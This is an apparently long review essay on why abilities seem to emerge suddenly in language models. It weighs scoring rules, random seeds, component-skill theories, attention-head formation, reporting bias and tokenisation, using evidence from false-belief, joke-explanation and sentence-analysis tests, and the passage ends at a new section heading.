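Graphs of emergent abilities usually show only one trained model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small networks at each size to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on numbers with 40. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data.

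At many sizes the networks split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, with few in between. The share of networks that succeeded rose gradually with size. Suppose it is 10, 30, 60 and 90 per cent at four successive sizes. A researcher who trains one network at each size will most likely see two failures followed by two successes, and will report a jump. Another researcher using different seeds may see the jump earlier or later. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of correct answers, so the scoring rule did not create them.

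They found something similar in a small language model from Alibaba's Qwen family, with half a billion parameters. They reset its last layer 80 times, each time retraining it on news mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When questions made up 10 per cent of the text, some of the retrained models scored near zero and others 25 per cent or more. The models that scored near zero had not learned to answer in the required format. A version three times as large scored at about chance or better every time.

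Learning the format might also explain part of the threshold that Du and colleagues found, since they used the same English exam questions. It probably doesn't explain the whole threshold, because the same models improved from the start on their reading test, which had a similar multiple-choice format.

Other results show jumps in continuous measures. In a 2025 study that Berti and colleagues describe, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Below a certain share of biographies, a model memorised almost none of the facts in them, even after seeing each biography thousands of times. The transition also appeared in the loss. Models also improve abruptly at using earlier text to predict later text. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, the benefit from earlier text, measured in units of loss, rose from less than 0.15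 to about 0.4.

By contrast, Sun and Wang's analysis of more than 5,700 models from a public leaderboard found no sharp transition on any of its 12 benchmarks, according to Berti and colleagues. This conflicts less with the other studies than it seems to, because an average over thousands of models can look smooth even if each model family improves suddenly at a different size.

Schaeffer's explanation therefore holds for only some cases. Scoring rules probably exaggerate many published jumps, especially when a long answer must match exactly, but some thresholds remain under every measure researchers have tried.

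### Beliefs, syntax trees and jokes

The scoring explanation fits the rise in false-belief scores best. Kosinski counted a task as solved only if the model completed all 16 sentences correctly. This works like Schaeffer's formula, with sentences in place of tokens, so small differences between models in accuracy per sentence become large differences in score.

The rule may also explain why davinci-003's score fell from 60 to 20 per cent when Kosinski added three true-belief controls, which quadrupled the number of sentences. Even if the new sentences were no harder for it than the old ones, a model that had solved 60 per cent of the tasks would be expected to solve only 13 per cent with the controls (0.6 to the power of four). The drop is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model wrongly treated characters as mistaken.

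But partial credit would not make every change look gradual. A model that assumed every character was mistaken would complete 10 of the 16 sentences correctly and solve no tasks. If its successor kept track of what characters knew, it would complete all 16. The partial-credit score would rise from 63 to 100 per cent, reflecting a real change in how the model answers. Scores for single sentences, separated by type of story, would show how much of GPT-4's improvement came from this kind of change.

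Street and colleagues marked each statement separately, so the 16-sentence rule also can't explain why GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5 on beliefs about beliefs. But two models are too few to show whether the improvement was sudden.

The argument works well for syntax trees, because a tree counts as correct only if every part is right. Suppose that drawing both trees for an ambiguous sentence takes 16 decisions about which words belong together and what to call each group. A model that makes 93 per cent of these decisions correctly will get both trees right 31 per cent of the time, and one that makes 97 per cent correctly will do so 61 per cent of the time. The real scores were similar, at most 33 per cent for the older models and 63 per cent for o1. However, some of the older models' mistakes were not near misses, such as Llama 3.1's labelling of "Eliza wanted" as a verb.

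The argument works less well for the sound rules of invented languages. Stating where a sound changes takes only a few words, such as "between vowels". If markers scored what comes before the sound and what comes after it separately, a rise from 14 to 63 per cent in fully correct answers would still imply a rise from about 37 to 79 per cent in each half. All-or-nothing marking also cannot explain Claude Opus 4.8's wide lead over mid-sized open models at the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, where explanations earned points as well as translations.

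The way tests are scored explains least about progress on jokes. HumorBench already gives partial credit, and scores on it rose in fairly even steps from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 to o3. Giving credit only when a model got every element would have widened the gaps between models only a little, because the average caption has fewer than two elements. Scores for predicting which caption readers prefer barely rose from 2024 to 2025, so there is no jump to explain on that task.

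The impression that models suddenly understood jokes in 2022 came largely from a few published examples of PaLM explaining them. The choice of examples may have produced that impression, but a scoring rule cannot have. Readers could not tell whether a smaller model could have explained the same jokes.

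## Do complex abilities wait for their component skills?

Some abilities improve abruptly even on measures that give partial credit, so scoring cannot explain the whole delay. Another explanation is that a complex task requires several simpler skills, and a model that lacks one of them will usually fail.

To explain the weasel caption, for example, a model has to recognise a politician, notice that he is addressing animals, know that people call politicians weasels, notice that the word also means an animal, and put all this into a clear explanation. Suppose it manages four of these steps 95 per cent of the time but notices the second meaning only 20 per cent of the time. If its mistakes are independent, its share of correct explanations is

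0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.2 ≈ 0.16.

Raising only the weakest skill to 0.9 increases the share of correct explanations to about 0.73, while perfecting the other four would raise it only to 0.20. This is the p^L calculation for long answers, with unequal probabilities. Partial credit would make the improvement from raising the weakest skill look small, because the average score across the five skills would rise from 80 to 94 per cent while the share of correct explanations more than quadrupled.

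A single weak skill explains why an ability is late but not why it appears suddenly. If the model gradually gets better at noticing second meanings, its explanations will improve just as gradually. The ability jumps only if the weak skill itself appears suddenly or several skills improve together. If all five skills rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the share of correct explanations would rise from 8 to 59 per cent.

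Mistakes are rarely independent. An obscure cartoon may be difficult at every step, so that the mistakes at each step fall on the same cartoons. The share of correct explanations would then equal the accuracy of the weakest skill, rising from 0.2 to 0.9 when that skill improves. If the mistakes instead overlapped as little as possible, the share would rise from zero to 0.7. Improving the weakest skill makes a large difference in both cases.

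A more serious problem is that the list of skills may be incomplete, because combining them may be a skill too. Steele and Katz (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, had models read fictional documents and guess passwords made from scattered facts, such as a relative's name and birth year. Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, found 82 per cent of the relevant facts but guessed only 20 per cent of the passwords. Even if every password had required four facts, a model that found 82 per cent of them should have been able to guess about 45 per cent of the passwords. The newer Llama 3, with eight billion parameters, found 92 per cent of the facts and guessed 80 per cent of the passwords. Each model had only 15 passwords to guess, but the results suggest that Llama 2's main weakness was in putting the facts together.

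### Rare skills come late

One skill may lag behind others because it is seldom useful for predicting text. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory around this idea. It has three assumptions:

- Knowledge and skills come in indivisible units, called quanta, and a model either has a unit or lacks it.
- Models learn the most useful units first.
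- Some units are useful much more often than others. The kth most used unit helps with a share of the text proportional to 1/k^(1 + α), where α is a positive number.

Each new unit lowers the loss only on text that uses it. Adding up the loss from all the units that a model has not yet learned gives

loss ≈ lowest possible loss + constant / n^α,

where n is the number of units learned. Every unit arrives suddenly, but later units affect less and less of the text, so the total loss falls smoothly.

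Michaud and colleagues estimated α at about 0.083 from Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. On that estimate, the 1,000th most used unit is useful about 1,800 times less often than the first. If a model needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn a unit, it will need about 1,800 times as much text to learn the 1,000th unit as the first. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies this theory and points out that, if it holds, rereading the same text does not help, because repetition adds no new examples of rare skills.

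The theory worked well on an artificial problem. Michaud and colleagues gave small networks 500 subtasks. In each, the network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. Some subtasks came up far more often than others. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, starting with the common ones, while their average error fell smoothly.

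The pattern was less clear in real text. For some tokens in Pythia's test text, the loss dropped at one particular model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most tokens depends on many units, just as height depends on many genes. They expect a whole task to show a jump only if it relies on one unit or on several that models learn at about the same time, which matches the arithmetic of the weasel joke.

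They also tried to find the units by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which of the model's parameters mattered for predicting them. In one group, the tokens all continued a series of numbers. The group sizes fell off roughly as the theory predicts, with an exponent of 1.24 instead of 1.08, but the method's margin of error was at least 0.2. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete units.

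They also treat the units as independent, although one skill may depend on another. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory can accurately predict how fast loss falls as models grow, but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training. The paper proposes a "domino" model, in which finishing one skill causes the model to start learning the next. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites other work in which broad training supplied the prerequisites for a narrow skill. If skills depend on one another, a common skill could be learned late because it depends on a rare one.

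### How soon combinations follow

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) focus on how models learn to combine skills. They picture language as a large set of skills and a much larger set of passages, each requiring a few skills chosen at random. A model understands a passage if it can answer multiple-choice questions about it. Its competence at a skill is its success rate on passages that require that skill, and its competence at a combination of skills is its success rate on passages that require all of them.

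Their example is computer scientist Terry Winograd's sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who feared violence, a reader has to resolve the pronoun, understand "because" and know something about councils and demonstrations. People are certain of the answer. A model that gives the councilmen and the demonstrators equal probability has a loss of about 0.69 on that question, which it could avoid entirely by understanding the sentence.

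Arora and Goyal assume that a model's avoidable loss on ordinary text closely tracks misunderstandings of this kind. In the Chinchilla formula, the avoidable loss is the loss above the constant term, and it roughly halves when the parameters and the training text both increase tenfold.

Their main result follows from joining passages together. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10 per cent of passages, and a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, makes mistakes on 5 per cent. If the researchers join the larger model's passages in random pairs, at most 10 per cent of the pairs will contain a mistake. If each passage requires k skills, each pair of passages requires 2k, which can be treated as k pairs of skills. The calculation therefore guarantees the larger model the same competence on pairs of skills as it guarantees the smaller model on single skills. Another tenfold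 increase in both model size and training text gives the same competence on combinations of four.

This result is surprisingly strong, because most combinations of skills never appear in the training text. With 10,000 skills there are about 400 trillion possible combinations of four, far more than the number of passages in any model's training data. A model that is competent at even a tenth of them must have learned to combine skills that never appeared together in training.

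The theory predicts that models gradually get better at combining skills as they get better at the individual skills, though the combinations may come much later. To become as good at combinations of five skills as it was at single skills, a model would need roughly 200 times as many parameters and 200 times as much training text. That is the slowest pace the theory allows, so real progress could be faster.

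The theory's guarantees also apply to most skills, not to any particular one, so a few skills could lag far behind without contradicting it. The theory can't be used to identify the weak skill in a failed task, because every mistake counts against all the skills involved. Irony falls partly outside the theory. Arora and Goyal note that multiple-choice questions are a poor test of irony, since one of the options already explains the joke.

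### Controlled tests with images

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa, Lubana and colleagues trained small image generators in which they could measure every component skill. The generators drew large or small circles or triangles in red or blue. The training images showed only four of the eight combinations, and the hardest of the other four was a small blue triangle. Simple classifiers then checked the shape, colour and size of each generated image.

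The generator got rough shapes and sizes right by its fourth pass through the training images, but until about the tenth pass it drew nearly everything in red, the more common colour. By about the 20th pass it could draw blue objects that differed from a training image in one feature, but it couldn't draw the small blue triangle until around the 40th.

Okawa and colleagues scored the same images in two ways. The average accuracy for shape, colour and size improved smoothly. The product of the three accuracies stayed low until the generator learned to change the colour, then rose suddenly. They consider the smooth curve the misleading one.

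They also offer a simple formula. If a model needs n skills and has a chance p of acquiring each one at every step of training, the probability that it has all of them after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

With a 10 per cent chance per step, the waiting times are as follows.

| Skills needed | Steps until the model is more likely than not to have them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 26 |
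| 20 | 33 |

Going from five skills to 20 adds only 13 steps, but a single skill with a 1 per cent chance of being learned at each step takes 69 steps, longer than all 20 easier skills together. By this formula, an ability comes late mainly because one of its parts is rare or difficult, and the number of parts matters much less. The formula assumes that models learn skills independently and never forget them.

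The generators did not always meet the first condition. With a different choice of training images, one generator confused the features and drew triangles when asked for circles, and fine-tuning did not correct it. Tests on photographs of faces only partly reproduced the order in which the skills appeared. A follow-up study, *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and Lee, 2024), found that researchers could make similar generators change a feature by altering their internal activity before ordinary prompts had any effect. The skill that appeared late may therefore have been, at least in part, responding to the prompt rather than handling colour.

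### Do the parts come first?

Testing these theories on language models requires copies saved during training. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested about 20 such copies of each of ten open models on 53 simple tasks and 38 that combine simple ones. The models had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. One simple task was to turn "run" into "running", and another was to put a word into capitals. A combined task required both, so the model had to write "RUNNING".

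Different models learned the tasks in a similar order. Copying came early, followed by changing word forms, then translation and finally the more complicated combinations. The correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order. The similarity held only when Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached a fixed accuracy, such as 80 per cent. It largely disappeared when they set the threshold at a fraction of each model's own best score.

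In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the combined task no earlier than its parts. We would expect much the same result even if no skill depended on another. For example, writing "RUNNING" takes two correct steps, so a model will normally reach 80 per cent on it later than on either step alone.

The 22 exceptions are more informative. In 19 of them, models learned the combined task before one of its parts, and in three they learned it before both. All three involved finding the first letter of a word. Either the separate first-letter test had some difficulty of its own, or the models found another way to do the combined task. Neither possibility fits the simple idea that a model has to pass a test of every part before it can do the whole.

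Liu and colleagues also predicted how each combined task would improve during training, using the progress of tasks that the network represented similarly. Their predictions were off by an average of about 11 percentage points when based on both simple and combined tasks, and by about 24 when based only on simple ones. Combined tasks evidently share something that simple ones lack, which supports Steele and Katz's suggestion that combining is partly a separate skill.

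### Inside the network

None of this explains why a single skill would appear suddenly. The best evidence on that comes from attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and each earlier one, giving more weight to those that better match what the head has learned to select. The weights add up to 100 per cent, and the head passes on a mixture of information from the tokens in those proportions.

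Two heads can work together to continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text mentions "Clarissa Dalloway" and later contains "Clarissa" again, and that each name is one token:

1. At "Dalloway", a head in an early layer attends to the token just before it and records that this was "Clarissa".
2. At the second "Clarissa", a head in a later layer finds the token that carries this record, which is "Dalloway", and copies it as the prediction.

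*Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) calls the early component a previous-token head and the later one an induction head. Both are needed, because the induction head finds its match by reading the record that the previous-token head makes. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the process into five computations and traces the sudden improvement to three interacting groups of them.

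*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* reports that models suddenly got better at using earlier text at the same time as these heads formed. A single-layer model could not improve in the same way because it has no later layer to read the record.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested whether such heads cause abilities to appear. They studied Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. At each size they had ten models with different random starts, and more than 150 copies of each model saved over 143,000 training steps. They used simple prompts with one correct next token:

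- Finish a series of numbers that has already appeared once.
- Complete a word, "atten-tion", that appeared earlier in the text.
- Give the next number in a numbered list.
- Complete a sentence about John and Mary in which John gives something to Mary, where the right name is "Mary".

An ability counted as present once the model gave the correct token the highest probability. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to finish the series of numbers, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely among models of the same size.

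The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. Probability is continuous, so an all-or-nothing scoring rule cannot have produced the jump.

Baherwani and colleagues then transplanted attention patterns between copies. They ran a prompt through the copy saved just after the jump and recorded each head's attention pattern. They ran the same prompt through the copy saved just before the jump, but forced one head at a time to use its later pattern. They identified the 16 heads whose transplanted patterns most increased the probability of the correct token. When they transplanted all 16 patterns together, the earlier copy recovered most of the later copy's performance.

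For the series of numbers, these heads included a previous-token head and a head that found the number to copy. Both had spread their attention almost evenly before the jump. In the sentence about John and Mary, one head put much of its attention on "John" before the jump and most of it on "Mary" afterwards.

The earlier copy could therefore already turn the right information into the right answer, but it did not attend to that information. As in the weasel example, one part was missing and the others were largely in place. This case also provides an example of a weak skill that itself appears suddenly, which the arithmetic could not.

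The transplant gives the earlier copy a lot of help, though, because where a head attends depends on processing in the layers below. A pattern that points to "Mary" also carries over the result of that processing, including the choice of name. The experiment shows that the right attention was nearly enough, but it doesn't show that only the 16 heads were missing.

Experiments during training strengthen the case. Baherwani and colleagues trained small networks to predict rows of coloured cells, in which each cell's next colour depends on its neighbours. With 512 cells in a row, the networks made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers pushed the networks' attention heads towards the relevant cells, the networks began to improve after about 100 steps. Without that help, the networks took longer to start improving when the rows were longer, even though the rule stayed the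 same.

Networks with more heads learned faster. Baherwani and colleagues think each head has a separate chance of learning the right pattern, so a network with more heads is likely to find it sooner. That would help explain why larger models learn earlier and why the timing varies so much between random starts.

However, each jump occurred on a single prompt. The same model jumped at different times on other prompts for the same task, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually. GPT-3 has more than 400 times as many parameters as the largest of these models, and explaining a joke is far more complex than continuing a list. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether larger models acquire complex abilities in the same way.

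### How much depends on the random start

Zhao and colleagues had found that networks of the same size split into successes and failures at addition, and they found a similar split in grammar. They trained 80 small networks at each setting to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions such as "Does my unicorn move?" The training questions fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and an incorrect one, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The rules give different results for a sentence like "My unicorn that doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary, "doesn't", is not the main one.

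Most networks with three layers scored around 70 per cent on sentences that distinguished the rules, which means they applied neither rule consistently. Networks with six layers were more systematic. Most scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule. Even when the rest of the training text contained only sentences that favoured the correct rule, some networks learned the wrong one.

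In the addition experiments, the shallowest networks that learned to add longer numbers than they had trained on had three layers, but success became likely only at much greater depth. The smallest model that can learn an ability may therefore be much smaller than the first one in which researchers observe it.

On this evidence, a single large model could gain an ability early or late by luck. Nobody has measured how much luck matters for the largest models, because training one from 80 random starts would cost too much.

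### Jokes, beliefs and sentence analysis

Researchers have not yet traced the ability to explain jokes or draw syntax trees to the appearance of particular attention heads. But they have measured some of the component skills separately, and in a few cases supplied a missing component to see whether it helped.

The clearest case is predicting what a person believes. Many errors disappeared once Pi and colleagues told models that a person looking at a transparent container will recognise what is inside. The models could use this fact but had not inferred it unaided, much as the earlier Pythia copies could use information that their attention heads had failed to find.

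Other results on beliefs fit less well with the idea that complex abilities wait for their component skills. In Slater and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5 sometimes brought about a belief even though it had answered questions about that belief wrongly. Similarly, Liu and colleagues' models sometimes learned a combined task before its parts. A test of a component skill may therefore not measure the skill that a model uses in the complex task.

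On the sound-rule task in sentence analysis, o1 was far better than GPT-4 at finding where sounds change, but no better at finding which sounds change. We would expect this if a single weak skill had held GPT-4 back.

The puzzles in unfamiliar languages provide a more direct test, because Choudhary and colleagues supplied one of the component skills by marking the boundaries inside words. The better models then improved. We would expect this if the success rates for each skill multiply, because help with one skill makes a large difference only when the others are already strong. For example, raising one skill from 0.2 to 0.9 adds 57 percentage points to the overall success rate if the other four are at 0.95, but only about four points if they are at 0.5.

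The closest equivalent for jokes is the experiment in which Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o corrected descriptions, better explanations and readers' votes. Each helped, but none produced a jump in performance. The explanations helped slightly more after fine-tuning on votes than before, as we would expect if the effects of component skills multiply.

Choosing between two captions is also a poor test for a missing skill, because a model that lacks the skill completely will still be right half the time by guessing. Its score therefore cannot start near zero and rise. Written explanations would reveal more. Researchers could use the same cartoons to test separately whether a model knows the insult, notices the second meaning and can explain the whole joke.

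To connect these results with attention heads, researchers would need to test both the component skills and the complex ability in copies of one model saved at successive points in training. False-belief stories are probably the best place to start, because OLMo 2's saved copies are public and Sahin and colleagues have already found, in other models, heads that detect outdated beliefs.

The researchers could ask each copy where the object is, who saw it move, and where a character who missed the move will look. They could then check whether accuracy on the parts predicts accuracy on the whole, and find the attention heads responsible for the weakest part. The decisive test would be to transplant those heads' attention patterns from a later copy into an earlier one. For comparison, they could also transplant the patterns of heads for a part that the earlier copy already did well. If only the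 first transplant made the ability appear earlier, that would be strong evidence for the component explanation. If both transplants worked equally well, or neither did, the delay would need a different explanation.

The main obstacle is the cost of training. The smallest OLMo 2 model did badly on false-belief tasks, so the experiment needs a larger one. It also needs models trained from several random starts. The public models don't include these, so new ones would have to be trained with 13 billion parameters or more.

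## Was the needed information missing from text, or hidden from the models?

A model can acquire a component skill only if its training text contains something to learn it from. When people write, they leave out much of what they know because they expect readers to know it already. Other information, such as the spelling of a word, disappears from the model's input when a program divides the text into tokens. Either gap could have delayed an ability, however large the models were.

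### What writers leave out

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) reports word counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" appeared about 15 times as often as "was on time". Anyone who treated these counts as real-world frequencies would think that people murder more often than they breathe. Gordon and Van Durme called this mismatch between the world and written descriptions of it *reporting bias*.

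They trace it partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs but no more. People will mention that a man has one leg, for example, but hardly ever that he has two. People also prefer to write about what is interesting, so they mention murder more often than breathing.

Beliefs often go unstated for the same reason. If Sam reads the label on a bag, a storyteller has no need to add that she now believes it. Gordon and Van Durme list facts that people rely on but rarely state, including that people act for reasons and that in daylight they can see nearby things when nothing is in the way. Pi and colleagues had to spell out something close to the second fact before models could handle transparent containers. A joke also leaves its point unstated, because the audience is supposed to work it out. The cartoon of the man on the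 giant egg relies on readers knowing that humans do not lay eggs, which almost nobody writes down.

But text can imply a fact without stating it. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. "She was surprised to find popcorn in the bag" implies that she had expected something else. A model could learn a great deal from such clues if it were good enough at using them.

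Researchers have tested this with colours. Google's collection of digitised books contains "green banana" more often than "yellow banana", because writers seldom mention the usual colour. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) reported that the small models of the time exaggerated this bias. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested much larger models on 198 objects that have one typical colour, such as carrots. The models were given five worked examples and then chose from 11 colours.

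| Source of the answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Most frequent colour in Google's books | 44% |
| GPT-3, about 350 million parameters | 20% |
| GPT-3, about 6.7 billion | 54% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 82% |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 53% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 73% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 81% |

Models in the same family generally learned from the same text, so the larger ones probably had no extra information about carrots. They made better use of that text. Some longer passages may state the colours outright in ways that a count of neighbouring words would miss, but the smaller models had those passages too.

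Reporting bias still caused some errors. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) found that models distinguished possible events from impossible ones better than likely events from unlikely ones. Writers describe unlikely events more often than they happen, but rarely describe impossible ones. This could matter for jokes, because many depend on noticing that something is possible but odd.

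Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that only 0.1 per cent of picture captions in a huge web collection described where things were in relation to one another. People caption a photo "at the game today!" without counting the spectators. On tests of position, counting, negation and time, open models trained on captioned pictures averaged 54 points below people. Neither more data nor more parameters closed the gap, but captions written to more detailed instructions did help. A caption is short and has little context, so it probably offers fewer indirect clues than a novel or a conversation. Missing information can therefore hold a model back, but the colour results make it a weaker explanation for models trained on ordinary text.

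### Letters inside tokens

Letters are a different case, because every text contains them. A tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, replaces each token with a number that doesn't show how the token is spelled. Tokenisers also divide words differently. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), "antidisestablishmentarianism" becomes nine tokens for Claude but five for Gemini or Grok.

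The best-known symptom is that models miscounted the r's in "strawberry", which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes as a problem they had "until recently". But models do learn some spelling indirectly. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) asked models how often a given letter occurs in words of four to ten letters. GPT-4o was right 89 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 79 per cent. Models were much less accurate at giving the position of a letter's last occurrence, averaging 32 per cent.

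Uzan and Pinter found that counting errors depend only weakly on how the tokeniser divides a word, which suggests that tokens are not the main cause. Long words and high counts caused more trouble. The length of the token containing a letter mattered more when models had to find the letter's position, so tokens seem to hide the order of letters more than their presence.

Models can even encode the right count and still answer incorrectly. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested models with two to nine billion parameters that had to answer immediately. They scored close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing, and several nearly always answered "1". Yet the researchers could recover information about the right count from activity in the early and middle layers. Components in the last layers then reduced the probability of the correct answer.

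Giving models the letters directly helps. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) describes adding each token's spelling to the numbers that represent it inside the network. The model's count of the r's in "strawberry" changed from 2 to 3, but it still could not write any word backwards.

In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) retrained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to read single bytes, which in English means single letters. Its score without a chain of thought on a test of spelling and letter manipulation rose from 75 to 84 per cent. The original model had to break a word apart in its chain of thought before it could work on the letters. However, the new model wrote Chinese at about a quarter of the original speed, which helps explain why developers keep tokens.

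Current models handle most simple letter tasks well. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Given four worked examples, most models with at least 20-odd billion parameters scored 90 per cent or more at giving a word's length, checking whether it contains a letter and recognising palindromes. But every model scored under 7 per cent at copying out the text between two numbered positions in a long document.

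Where real words and random letter strings differed significantly in difficulty, the random strings were nearly always easier. Tokenisers cut them into smaller pieces, so less of the spelling is hidden. Typing errors also break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy by about 9 percentage points without reasoning and 15 with it.

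### Sounds and puns

Text conveys sound only indirectly, through spelling, rhymes and pronunciation guides. *P-CoT* (2025) cites evidence that models had learned many patterns of sound but did clearly worse than people on explicit tasks, such as naming words that rhyme with "education". Many rhymes can be recognised from spelling alone, so *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) used only rhyming pairs that differ in their last three letters.

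*Phun-Bench* (2026) reports that models had extensive knowledge of how to pronounce Chinese characters, but warns that they may have memorised this from online dictionaries without understanding sound. Reading smaller units of text does not give models an understanding of sound either, since the Qwen model that read bytes became worse at giving the pronunciation of characters.

Puns show whether this matters for humour. "Patience is a virtue heavy in wait" works because "wait" sounds like "weight", but the two words have different tokens. Other puns, such as the one on "weasel", use two meanings of a single spelling and need no knowledge of sound. In *Text Is Not All You Need*, Baluja (2024) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash puns of each kind as text, as computer-generated speech, or as the two together. GPT-4o then compared Gemini's explanations with human ones, and the table shows how often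 it preferred Gemini's.

| What Gemini received | Puns on sound | Puns on one spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 48% | 69% |
| Text and speech, main voice | 52% | 73% |
| Text and speech, two other voices | 45% and 45% | 71% and 73% |
| Speech only | 26% | 56% |

Gemini did worse on puns that depend on sound, as we would expect if sound was hard to learn from text. But adding the main voice helped about equally with sound puns and with puns on two meanings of the same spelling, which do not need sound. With the other two voices, Gemini explained sound puns slightly worse than with text alone. The four-point gain may be partly luck, and it is weak evidence that missing sound held the model back.

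The invented languages that Beguš and colleagues used are a better test of whether tokens hid the information. The researchers put spaces between the characters so that each was more likely to become its own token. A pilot study had shown that this improved performance, so tokenization had caused some of the difficulty. But given the same spaced-out words, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 still rarely found where a sound rule applied, while o1 usually did, so most of that gap must have another cause.

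### How much do the statistics of language explain?

For beliefs, the question is whether predicting text can teach a model to track what a character knows. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open models from five families, including Llama, Qwen and OLMo 2. They gave each model 192 passages in which someone moves an object and its owner either sees or misses the move, the same design as Kouwenhoven and colleagues' stories. They then compared the probabilities that the model gave to the object's old and new locations.

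In 14 of the 41 models, these probabilities depended reliably on whether the owner had seen the move. The models averaged 56 per cent correct, where guessing would get 50. The best, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, got 74.5 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent for 613 people who each completed one passage.

Trott and colleagues also tried to predict the human answers from each model's probabilities. For all 41 models, the prediction improved when they added whether the owner had seen the move. People therefore used that information in a way the models' probabilities did not capture. By contrast, the word "thinks" made people more likely to choose the original place whether or not the owner had seen the move, and the size of this effect in people was near the middle of the models' range. Models can apparently learn from text to associate "thinks" with mistakes more easily than they can learn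 to track who knows what.

Text may still contain enough information for models to match people. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, and the best model was only about eight points behind people. But size alone may not close that gap, since the best of seven larger models, most with at least 70 billion parameters, scored 73.4 per cent. The study did not test the strongest commercial models or let any model write a chain of thought before answering.

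### When the tests are in the training text

The opposite worry is that the training text contained the tests and their answers. Models trained after 2023 could have learned from Kosinski's stories, Ullman's altered versions and long arguments about the right answers. A correct count of the r's in "strawberry" now proves little about a model's ability, because so many people have posted the answer.

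Researchers can check whether a model may have memorised test passages by searching its training text. The passages Trott and colleagues used date from a 2023 study, so newer models could have memorised them. But Kouwenhoven and colleagues found none of their own similar stories in OLMo 2's public data, so memorised passages are unlikely to explain the best score. A search can still miss a paraphrase, and outsiders can't search the data when a company keeps it secret.

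Researchers can also test for memorisation by writing new test items or disguising old ones. o1 analysed invented languages, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved unpublished Olympiad problems, so neither could have recalled the answers. Disguising the spelling in older puzzles lowered the best models' scores, but the models still solved many of them. Memorisation therefore probably raised some scores, but it probably doesn't explain why the abilities appeared.

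Testing a model on new items cannot rule out that it learned the type of test. A researcher who explains that Sam believes the label because she cannot see into the bag writes down what storytellers leave out. A model that learns from many such explanations to track what characters have seen has gained a real skill, even if the explanations came from discussions of the test.

### Did the text change?

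The main objection to both explanations is that models gained these abilities while still learning mostly from text divided into tokens, so the information cannot have been entirely missing or hidden. The reply is that the text changed. Later models trained on far more of it than GPT-3 did, so even rarely stated facts would have appeared more often. Developers also added new kinds of data, including example answers and people's preferences.

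There is little evidence that the amount of text alone was the cause. The larger GPT-3 and PaLM models got more colours right without being trained on more text. Among the models Trott and colleagues tested, the number of parameters predicted accuracy on false-belief tasks, but the number of training tokens did not. That result is less decisive than it looks, because token counts differ mainly between model families, which also differ in design and in the kind of text they were trained on.

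The explanation that models lacked the right kind of data has better support, at least for some tasks. Training on readers' votes for captions supplied information about their taste that GPT-4o had lacked. But ordinary stories probably already contained the clues needed to understand false beliefs, and the smaller models could not yet use them.

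## Did reasoning training and fine-tuning create these abilities or bring them out?

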